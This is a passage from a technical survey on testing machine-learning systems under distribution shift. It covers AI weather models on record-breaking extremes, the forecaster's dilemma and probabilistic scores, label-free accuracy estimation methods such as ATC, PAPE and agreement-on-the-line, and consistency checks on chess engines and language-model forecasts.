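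This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast depended on storms elsewhere, but capping the rain left those storms in the training data and falsely taught the model that wet air and strong winds bring no more than 30 mm. If GraphCast had learned a general rule linking moisture to rain that could extend beyond any storm it had seen, this training would have damaged that rule too. Removing the storms and training from scratch would be a cleaner test, but the researchers judged it too expensive for GraphCast. They accept that some extrapolation remains possible.

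GraphCast also did poorly on the heaviest rain within the range of its training data. For five storms from 2020 to 2023 that brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. If a model predicts a sharp band of rain slightly out of place, a squared-error score penalises it both for the rain in the wrong place and for the rain missing from the right place, so training favours a blurred forecast. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation, since its one-day forecast reached 44 mm.

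### Physics-based models and broken records

Removing storms from the training data requires retraining, which is rarely practical for the largest models. Testers can instead score a finished model on records broken after its training data end. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land location and calendar month, they used the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, 162,751 readings broke heat records, 32,991 broke cold records and 53,345 broke wind records. A single heatwave can account for many of the heat readings, because the researchers counted each grid cell separately.

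Zhang and colleagues compared the learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events alone, HRES was better at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if each location had a soft cap near its old record.

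### What happens when the outcome selects the cases

Several later papers object that a perfect forecast of the average would show some of the same errors. Suppose the record at some place is 40 °C, and on each of 100 days the best information available gives an 80% chance of 36 °C and a 20% chance of 41 °C. The average is 37 °C, and a network trained to minimise squared error would learn to predict that. The record would be broken on about 20 of the days, but the network would not forecast a record on any of them.

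| Forecast | Mean squared error, all 100 days | Mean squared error, the 20 record days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 37 °C, the correct average | 4 | 16 |
| Always 41 °C | 20 | 0 |
| 36 or 41 °C, drawn at random with the correct chances | 8 | 20 |

Over all 100 days, the average is the best of the three forecasts. On the record days it is always 4 degrees too low, and the useless forecast of 41 °C every day looks perfect. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The shortfall also grows with the margin by which the record is broken, since a forecast of 37 °C is 4 degrees too low on a day of 41 °C and 6 degrees too low on a day of 43 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that we should expect growing underprediction whether or not a model can extrapolate.

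The last row of the table shows that this can't be the whole explanation. A random draw from the possible outcomes does worse than the average even on the record days, so HRES can't have done better there just because it is a single simulation. It must have predicted extremes too readily, had better information about them, or been checked against data that favored it.

There is evidence for the first of these. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that HRES forecasts records much more often than the learned models, and that all the models contain similar amounts of information. The ranking mostly depends on how heavily a score penalises misses compared with false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after the same statistical recalibration of every model, GraphCast and FuXi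 were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings. The ranking changed little at record thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and separately checked the cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record. HRES still performed better. The objection therefore weakens their evidence for a soft cap but doesn't explain all of HRES's advantage.

### Scoring a probability instead

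The tester can avoid the dilemma by fixing a threshold beforehand and scoring a probability forecast on every day. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if a record is set and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the example, an honest forecast of 20% scores 0.64 on each of the 20 record days and 0.04 on each of the other 80, for an average of 0.16. Always forecasting 100% averages 0.80, and always forecasting 0% averages 0.20. Every other fixed probability also averages more than 0.16. But if the tester kept only the record days, 100% would again score best, so a probabilistic score helps only if she also keeps the days without a record.

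The Brier score ignores how far the record is broken. For that, researchers use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

score = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz, over all z above the threshold u

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the temperature that occurred, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. With u at 40 °C, the honest forecast again averages 0.16. A forecast that puts the 20% chance at 45 °C instead of 41 °C has the same Brier score, but its average threshold-weighted score doubles to 0.32.

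In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) applied both scores to forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They tested two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), each of which produces an ensemble of 50 or more possible forecasts. The share of forecasts above the old record is the predicted probability of breaking it. They compared the two models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS, and with a version of IFS corrected using its past errors.

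| System | Improvement over IFS in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Observed records per record forecast, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member, 12 hours to 5 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| IFS | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The last column selects cases by their outcome, so it leaves out false alarms. The corrected IFS misses as few records as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it forecasts too many. Its Brier score, which includes those false alarms, is much worse than WeatherNext 2's.

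### Which findings conflict

The results on heat count against a prediction by Zhang and colleagues that probabilistic models would probably have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data. The results don't contradict the measurements in the same paper, which tested different models in a different year and compared them with a single run instead of an ensemble. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models.

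Van Velthoven and colleagues extend the comparison to cold and wind. They tested four learned ensembles against IFS in 2022, moving the threshold further beyond the old record in steps scaled to local variability. The learned models did better than IFS on heat and cold at almost every step and lead time, and their advantage on heat grew further out. Their advantage on wind shrank at longer lead times and when the old record was broken by a larger margin. The temperature results don't fit a general claim that learned models fail beyond the record, but the wind results are a reason not to claim the opposite.

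The two teams disagree about IFS. Wessel and colleagues find that it forecasts too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues find that it forecasts too many of the deep ones. This may be partly because they used different data as the ground truth. Wessel's team mainly used the atmospheric states from which HRES forecasts start, while Van Velthoven's mainly used ERA5. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record heat readings and the HRES data 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel's team switched to ERA5, IFS had better Brier scores than the learned models when forecasting records at midnight Greenwich time three days ahead. Both learned models beat IFS again when the team used readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither model had trained directly. WeatherNext 2's advantage three days ahead was 10%, less than half its advantage on the HRES data.

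Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three learned ensembles with IFS on 178 storms, scoring each ensemble by the probability density it gave to the storm's observed positions. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat IFS on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. GenCast beat IFS on 78% of those storms and on 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts up to several days ahead, while IFS stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

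This result agrees with the FourCastNet experiment, in which the model trained without strong storms still predicted their paths. But this was a much easier test of performance on unseen conditions. It included storms with winds as low as 64 knots, the minimum for a hurricane, so the training data probably contained stronger storms than most of those tested.

The weak winds may come from that data. ERA5 itself understates cyclone winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the 2025 models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on the HRES data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a learned model also trained on a dedicated cyclone database forecast intensity better than specialised regional models, so weak winds are not inherent to learned models.

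### Designing the test

A tester who borrows from this work has to decide whether "unseen" means new to one place or new to all the training data. When London passed 40 °C in July 2022, that was new for London but not for Seville. A model that forecasts such a local record well is a good choice for the next one of its kind, but it may have relied on examples from elsewhere. To test extrapolation, the tester would have to remove events with the same mechanism from the training data, wherever they occurred, as Sun and colleagues did, and train a control model with the same amount of other data removed. This tests a different model from the one people will use, so it makes sense to do both tests and report local and global novelty separately.

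Selecting cases by outcome also causes problems outside weather forecasting. If a bank compares fraud detectors only on confirmed frauds, a detector that flags every payment will get the top score. The bank should define the difficult cases by something it knows beforehand, such as a payment being larger than any the customer has made before, and test the detectors on all such payments, including the legitimate ones.

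Meteorologists can also simulate storms stronger than any on record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) did this by slightly altering the starting conditions of real hurricanes in a weather model, but the resulting storms are scenarios rather than observations. For climate projections decades ahead, the observations needed to check them will come too late to help.

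## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Testing on a held-out shift measures how a system coped with some other change in conditions, but it doesn't use inputs from the new conditions. Testers often have many of these inputs long before anyone labels them. A hospital that installs a program for reading chest X-rays, for example, will have thousands of its own images within weeks, but its radiologists have no time to check the program's reading of each one. Several methods use such unlabelled images to estimate how often the program is right.

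The example of two worlds with the same inputs showed that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. The methods differ in what they assume and in whether the tester could tell from the data that the assumption is false.

### Counting the confident answers

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of these numbers, so an average confidence of 0.83 on the new inputs gives an estimate of 83%. This works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks are often overconfident, and their calibration tends to get worse when conditions change. Even so, *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen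 and colleagues, 2025) found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many of its tests on synthetic data, though the ranking depended heavily on the case.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that doesn't need calibrated scores. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled inputs from the old conditions. The tester finds the threshold that exactly 900 of the confidence scores on those inputs exceed, say 0.62. She then runs the classifier on 1,000 new inputs. If 780 of the new scores exceed 0.62, she estimates the new accuracy at 78%.

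Some answers above the threshold will be wrong and some below it will be right. The threshold is set so that these two groups are the same size on the old data. If 50 of the 900 confident answers were wrong, then 50 of the other 100 were right. ATC assumes that the two groups are also the same size on the new data. If 110 of the 780 confident answers are now wrong and only 40 of the other 220 are right, the true accuracy is 71%, and ATC's estimate of 78% is 7 points too high. She could not detect this error from the scores, because ATC returns a plausible percentage whether or not the threshold still fits.

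### Missed diagnoses and false alarms on X-rays

Accuracy is often the wrong thing to estimate for a medical classifier. If 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, a program that never reports one is right 95% of the time. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues therefore extended ATC to estimate false alarms and missed cases separately (*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, 2025). They set one threshold for images the classifier marks as diseased and another for images it marks as healthy.

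Suppose the classifier marks 200 of 1,000 new X-rays as diseased and the other 800 as healthy. If the first threshold gives an estimate that 70% of the diseased verdicts are right, 140 are true cases and 60 are false alarms. If the second threshold gives 95% for the healthy verdicts, the classifier has missed 40 cases. Its estimated recall is then 78% (140 of 180 cases), although its estimated accuracy is 90%.

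The researchers trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays, and applied each classifier to the other two collections. The estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points when the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and by about 5 points when they came from the others. The two-threshold version of ATC did best overall across the clinical measures.

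In one of two controlled experiments that showed how the estimates go wrong, the researchers drew white bars on the sides of X-rays so that the bars usually appeared with fluid around the lungs. This pattern held in 80% of the training images, and the classifier learned to use the bars. They then built test sets in which fewer and fewer images fitted the pattern. The estimates fell as accuracy fell, but stayed too high because the classifier remained too confident on images that broke the pattern.

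In the other experiment, only the share of patients with fluid changed, from 38% to values between 5% and 95%, and every method made large errors on at least some measures. To see why, suppose a classifier detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. When 38% of patients have the condition, 83% of its positive results are right. When 5% have it, only 30% are right, because most positive results come from the much larger group of healthy people. If the classifier was calibrated at 38% and gives every positive result a confidence of 0.83, an estimate based on that confidence will stay at 83%.

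Flühmann and colleagues recommend that hospitals also identify which kind of shift they face. Images alone generally cannot show this, but a hospital may know from its admissions or referrals that a disease has become rarer. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents an alternative method for cases where the class proportions and a few of the features shift together. It proves that unlabelled data can identify such a shift, provided that the shift has this form.

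### Reweighting and recalibration

If the tester assumes covariate shift, she can reweight the old labelled data to resemble the new inputs, a method called importance weighting. The system's weighted accuracy on the old data is then an estimate of its accuracy on the new inputs.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use the same weights to correct the classifier's confidence. They call their method probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE). The tester first trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If this gives an old input a probability h of being new, the input's weight is

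w = (number of old inputs / number of new inputs) × h / (1 − h)

She then uses the weighted examples to estimate how often the answer is positive at each confidence score, and corrects the scores on the new inputs to match those rates.

Suppose a classifier predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, and gives a score of 0.8 to everyone in a group that is half urban and half rural. In the old data, 90% of the urban members and 70% of the rural members earn that much, so the score is correct on average. In the new data, three quarters of the group are rural. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, each old rural example gets a weight of 1.5 and each old urban example a weight of 0.5. The corrected score is (0.5 × 90% + 1.5 × 70%) / 2, or 75%. The tester averages such probabilities over all the new people to estimate the classifier's accuracy, or any other measure that depends on counts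 of right and wrong answers.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data. They trained classifiers on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on labelled data from 2016, and estimated accuracy on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Even a perfect estimate of the underlying accuracy would differ slightly from a batch's measured accuracy by chance, so they divided each error by the standard error for a batch of that size. On this scale, chance alone gives an average error of about 0.8.

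| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy, in standard errors |
| --- | --- |
| PAPE | 0.97 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| Recalibration without weights | 1.08 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| Assuming that accuracy has not changed | 1.62 |

For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so all the differences here are small. ATC was barely better than assuming that accuracy had not changed, and two other methods were worse than that assumption. PAPE's lead grew in the batches where accuracy had changed most, which are the ones that matter to someone monitoring a system. Three of the four authors work at NannyML, a model-monitoring company, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

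The paper also proves that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy cannot exceed the average calibration error of the corrected scores on the new data. The tester can't measure that calibration error without new labels, but she can check the weights for problems. If the second classifier separates old inputs from new ones almost perfectly, the few old examples that look new get very large weights. An old input with h = 0.99 counts 99 times, so a few such inputs can determine the estimate. Beyond the range of the old data, as with the engineer's stops from 130 km/h, there are no old examples to weight. PAPE also needs more labelled data as the number of features grows, so it suits tables with a modest number of columns better than images.

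### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Where accuracy on the line holds, a tester who knows the line can calculate a model's accuracy in the new conditions from its accuracy in the old ones. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line for neural networks without labels from the new conditions. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and plotted each pair's agreement on the new data against its agreement on the old data. When the networks' accuracies lie on a line, the agreements usually lie on nearly the same line.

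The line is straight on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve using the inverse of the normal cumulative curve, written Φ⁻¹. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(new) = a × Φ⁻¹(old) + b

where "old" and "new" can be either the accuracies of one network or the agreements of a pair. The tester needs several networks trained for the same task, labelled data from the old conditions and unlabelled inputs from the new ones. She fits a and b to the agreements, then puts each network's old accuracy into the formula.

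Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of old inputs agree on about 71% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of old inputs agree on about 56%. On the probit scale, the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.6. For a network with 90% accuracy on the old data, the probit value is 1.28, so the predicted value on the new data is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.55, which converts to an accuracy of about 71%. For a network with 95% accuracy on the old data, the predicted accuracy is 81%.

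Baek and colleagues also refine this estimate using how often each pair of networks agrees. Suppose two networks, both right on 90% of the old data, agree on 88% of old inputs and 70% of new ones. The line predicts only 68% agreement on the new inputs, so the refined method raises the estimate of their average accuracy from 71% to 73%. Each pair gives one equation for its average accuracy, and the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations, which requires at least three networks. If only one network is available, copies saved at different points in its training can be used instead, with slightly larger errors.

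The researchers compared the refined method with ATC on shifts between image datasets, usually with at least 150 networks per shift. R² here measures how closely the agreements follow a line.

| New data | R² of the agreement line | Average error of agreement method (points) | Average error of ATC (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of a set of small photographs | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
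| CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2, a re-creation of a larger photograph set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Baek and colleagues report that the estimate is off by 2 points or less where agreement follows a line, but CIFAR-10.2 is a clear exception. On that dataset, the agreement line has a slope of 0.84, while the accuracy line has a slope of 0.77. With the paper's intercepts, the agreement line predicts 80% accuracy on the new photographs for a network that scored 90% on the old ones, but the accuracy line gives 76%. So agreements can follow an almost perfect line and still give an estimate that is several points too high.

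### Where the line breaks

The method's main advantage over ATC is that the tester can predict some of its failures. On the Camelyon17 tissue samples, networks with the same accuracy at the old hospitals differed widely at the new one, so their accuracies did not follow a line. The agreements did not follow a line either (R² = 0.23), which the tester can check without any labels from the new hospital. With a fit this poor, she should not use the prediction.

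A spurious correlation is harder to spot. For *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several image datasets that contained a common group and a rare one. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the rare group was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The common group made up about 90% of the training data but only half of the new data. Plotting each model's accuracy on the rare group against its accuracy on the common one produced a crescent. On the probit scale, the relation stayed curved if the dataset had a spurious correlation, but became straight if the rare group was merely rare.

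Along part of such a curve, models that score better on the ordinary data do worse on the new data. Suppose model A is right on 95% of the common group and 55% of the rare one, while model B is right on 98% and 45%. B scores higher in the old 90:10 mix, with 92.7% to A's 91.0%, but lower in an even mix, with 71.5% to A's 75.0%.

Liang and colleagues found that agreement systematically overestimates accuracy in these datasets. Models that have all learned to call indoor animals cats will wrongly agree that a photograph of an indoor dog shows a cat. Agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. The tester might notice that the agreements follow a curve, but if her models all have similar accuracies, she will see only a short piece of it, which may look straight.

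The agreement method does best on shifts that show accuracy on the line, and Salaudeen and colleagues consider such benchmarks misspecified for testing resistance to spurious correlations. Low errors on these benchmarks, like those in the table, are therefore good evidence that the method will work on another shift of that kind, such as a new collection of similar photographs, but weak evidence that it will work in a hospital where a spurious cue may have disappeared.

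Models can also make the same mistakes because of how developers built them. A foundation model is a large model trained on very broad data and then adapted, often lightly, to a particular task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined whether several adapted copies of one such model differ enough for the method to work. Shuffling the training data, or giving each copy a different part of it, left the copies agreeing almost as often on new data as on old, which makes the predicted accuracy too high. Only starting the final layer from different random values reliably gave the right line. On corrupted photographs, the average error was about 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 37% with shuffled data. Neither kind of line appeared on the Camelyon17 tissue, even with random final layers.

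### Bringing in a broader model

Another way to get different mistakes is to compare the classifier with a second model trained on much broader data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which takes this newer approach, addresses image classification under covariate shift, using the classifier, its labelled source data and the unlabelled new images. A specialised classifier performs its task well in the old conditions, and a broader model may handle the change better.

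A simple calculation with two classes shows what the second model can contribute. Suppose it is right on 90% of the new images, and agrees with the classifier on 74% of them. If the two make mistakes independently, the classifier's accuracy p satisfies

0.74 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

so p is 80%. But if the classifier also gets every image wrong that the broader model gets wrong, the same agreement means an accuracy of only 64%. If they never err on the same image, it means 84%. The tester also has to find out that the second model is right 90% of the time, which is the original problem again for a different model. She may have better evidence there, for example if other people have tested the broader model on many kinds of image.

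The foundation-model study gives some reason to expect text and image models to behave differently. Models trained on different collections of text still followed matching lines for accuracy and agreement on language tasks. For images, earlier work suggests that the training collection can change how accurate a model remains in new conditions, even among models with the same accuracy in ordinary conditions, so a mixed group of image models may not follow a single line.

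### Adding a few labels

A tester who can label even 20 of the new inputs can estimate accuracy much better. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), which combines such labels with a larger unlabelled set and the scores of several classifiers.

Suppose three programs score 1,020 online comments for toxicity, and moderators label 20 of the comments. Each comment can be plotted as a point whose three coordinates are its scores. Toxic comments tend to form one cloud of points and harmless comments another. SSME first guesses the class of each unlabelled comment from the average of its three scores. It then estimates the shapes of the two clouds and uses them to revise the guesses, repeating these two steps many times while the 20 labelled comments keep their labels. If an unlabelled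 comment ends up with a 90% chance of being toxic, it counts as 0.9 of a correct answer for a program that marked it as toxic.

With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases, SSME's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points over five tasks, including hospital admissions and toxic comments. The closest rival was off by 3.4. Estimates from the 20 labels alone had errors 5.6 times as large as SSME's. That advantage fell to 3 times with 50 labels and 1.6 times with 100, because the labels alone become more informative. (Across all measures, the paper's abstract puts SSME's error at 2.4 times lower than the next best method's. According to the results section, 2.4 is how much the next best method improves on labels alone, which would make SSME about 2.1 times better than that method.)

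SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so the 20 comments must be a random sample of the new ones. Last year's labels, though plentiful, cannot be used. Shanmugam and colleagues leave the problem of distribution shift between the two sets to future work. The clouds must also correspond to the classes. If all three programs score sarcastic insults as harmless, those insults will lie inside the harmless cloud. A labelled insult in the wrong cloud would be a warning, but if only 2% of comments are sarcastic insults, a sample of 20 has a two-thirds chance of containing none.

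### An alarm instead of an estimate

Sometimes a hospital only needs to know when its classifier has become worse. A simple monitor raises an alarm when new inputs differ from old ones, but many differences don't make the classifier worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M), which is designed to ignore harmless changes.

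One monitoring method uses a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Drawing settings from that range gives many variants, all reasonably consistent with the training data. On a batch of held-back old inputs, the monitor records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main classifier. Repeating this on many random batches shows how much disagreement is normal. In use, the monitor does the same with a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the normal values. The false-alarm rate in unchanged conditions is then at most about 5%. If the inputs have changed but the variants still agree, there is no alarm.

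Nguyen and colleagues tried this on hospital records, with a classifier that predicts death within 14 days. The patients changed after 2017, and monitors that measure distance between datasets raised many alarms, although the classifier's performance hardly fell. D3M raised no alarms over this drift. The researchers then trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test batches. This harmed the classifier's performance, and D3M detected the problem more often as the share of older patients rose.

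With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected deterioration in 99% of trials on the Camelyon17 tissue images, 74% on CIFAR-10.1 and 69% on a set of heart-disease records. Other methods reached 83% on CIFAR-10.1 and 98% on the heart-disease records. D3M's figures include only runs that kept the false-alarm rate within its limit. Detecting that performance has dropped at a new hospital is easier than measuring the size of the drop, which may explain why D3M did well on Camelyon17 while the agreement method had errors of more than 5 points there.

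Like PAPE, D3M assumes covariate shift. It also needs variants that respond differently when conditions change. If they all depend on the same spurious cue, they can all be wrong without disagreeing.

### When the correct answers change

These methods work poorly when data recording changes along with the population. Suppose a hospital begins to record weight in pounds, so that a 70 kg patient appears as 154. Importance weighting would make earlier patients who weighed 154 kg count for more in the estimate. The right correction is to match the new record to an earlier 70 kg patient and keep that patient's label. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on estimating performance has made strong assumptions about the source of a change, and addresses cases where population changes and data faults occur together.

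Concept shift is worse because it may leave the inputs unchanged. For example, the income classifier uses people's age, occupation and working hours to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. If every wage rises by 10% while those inputs stay the same, some people for whom "no" was correct now earn more than $50,000. The classifier gives them the same answers as before, with the same confidence. The comparison models' answers and the old labels don't change either. ATC, PAPE, the agreement method and D3M have no other information to use, so the estimates stay the same, D3M raises no alarm, and more sophisticated versions of these methods would do no better.

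SSME can detect such a change only through its new labels, and 20 may not be enough. If accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, a random sample of 20 should contain about 14 correct answers instead of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 100 should contain about 70 instead of 80, and with a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, the tester would usually notice the difference.

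## Checking answers that nobody can grade

Labeling even 20 randomly chosen examples can greatly improve an accuracy estimate, but sometimes nobody can label even one. A chess engine stronger than any person may estimate White's winning chances at 80%, and no human expert can tell whether 75% would have been better. A forecast about 2035 cannot yet be checked against the outcome. A tester can still catch some wrong answers by asking the system several related questions and checking whether the answers can all be true together.

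### Finding an error without the right answer

Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns on a map where every road is two-way. It gives 412 km for the outward trip and 398 km for the return. The tester doesn't know the length of the shortest route, but it must be the same in both directions, so at least one answer is wrong. (Here she can even tell which, since driving the 398 km route backwards beats 412 km. She still doesn't know whether 398 km is right.)

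Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this idea in a general form. The tester needs a relation P among inputs and a relation Q among answers, both of which people can check. Whenever P holds among the inputs, Q must hold among the correct answers. A system f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the route example, P is "the same two towns in the opposite order" and Q is "the lengths are equal". If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the answers is wrong.

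The share of failures also gives a minimum error rate. If the route planner fails the check on 100 of 1,000 separate pairs of trips, at least 100 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. But all 2,000 could be wrong, because two wrong answers pass the check if they are equal.

### Programs without an oracle

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle, which software engineers call the oracle problem. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" and pointed out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer. One remedy she discussed was to have someone write a second program independently and compare the outputs. In differential testing, engineers similarly give the same inputs to several programs meant to do the same job, such as compilers for one programming language,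 and investigate every disagreement.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, needs only one program. The tester runs the program on an input, then runs it again after changing the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, where replacing a word with a synonym should not change the classification. Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a form of metamorphic testing.

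Language models have made the oracle problem more common, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026). Companies that trained their own classifiers had to collect labelled data first and could keep some of it for testing, but companies that build on a ready-made language model usually have no labelled data.

Physics also supplies relations that correct answers must satisfy, and these can link an input to its own output. Suppose a 2 kg glider moving at 3 m/s on a frictionless track hits a stationary 1 kg glider, with springs between them so that no energy is lost. The total momentum (6 kg·m/s) and kinetic energy (9 joules) must be the same before and after the collision.

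| Predicted speeds afterwards, 2 kg and 1 kg glider | Momentum | Energy | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 3 m/s | 5 | 5.5 | Fails both checks |
| 1.5 and 3 m/s | 6 | 6.75 | Fails on energy |
| 3 and 0 m/s | 6 | 9 | Passes, but wrong |
| 1 and 4 m/s | 6 | 9 | Correct |

In the third row, the moving glider has passed through the other one. The tester needs another check to catch that, such as checking that the gliders stay in the same order.

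### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tried their checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its rating should not change when the two sides swap positions, or after a player makes the only legal move. It should barely change after the engine's own recommended move. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating either.

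| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after its recommended move was played.

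These rates depend on how the tester picks the positions. When the researchers replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions to widen the gap in ratings, the share of gaps above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2%. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Language models do much worse at chess. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate 500 pawnless positions before and after a half-turn of the board. Even the most consistent model gave ratings within three pawns' worth of each other on only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. One model gave ordinary scores to both positions in only 32 of the 500 pairs, so an average over those pairs would have hidden most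 of its failures. On the other changes Hu and colleagues tried, the most consistent models were generally also the most accurate, though the top two swapped places between the two rankings.

Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
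| --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question. The researchers measured this variation by asking the identical question four times, and found that it explained less than 20% of the strong violations on reworded questions.

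Legal decisions can be impossible to grade for a different reason. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They attribute the low rate to the small number of facts in each record, which let the model apply a simple rule. The model could apply such a rule consistently and still make decisions that are legally wrong.

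### Putting a price on a contradiction

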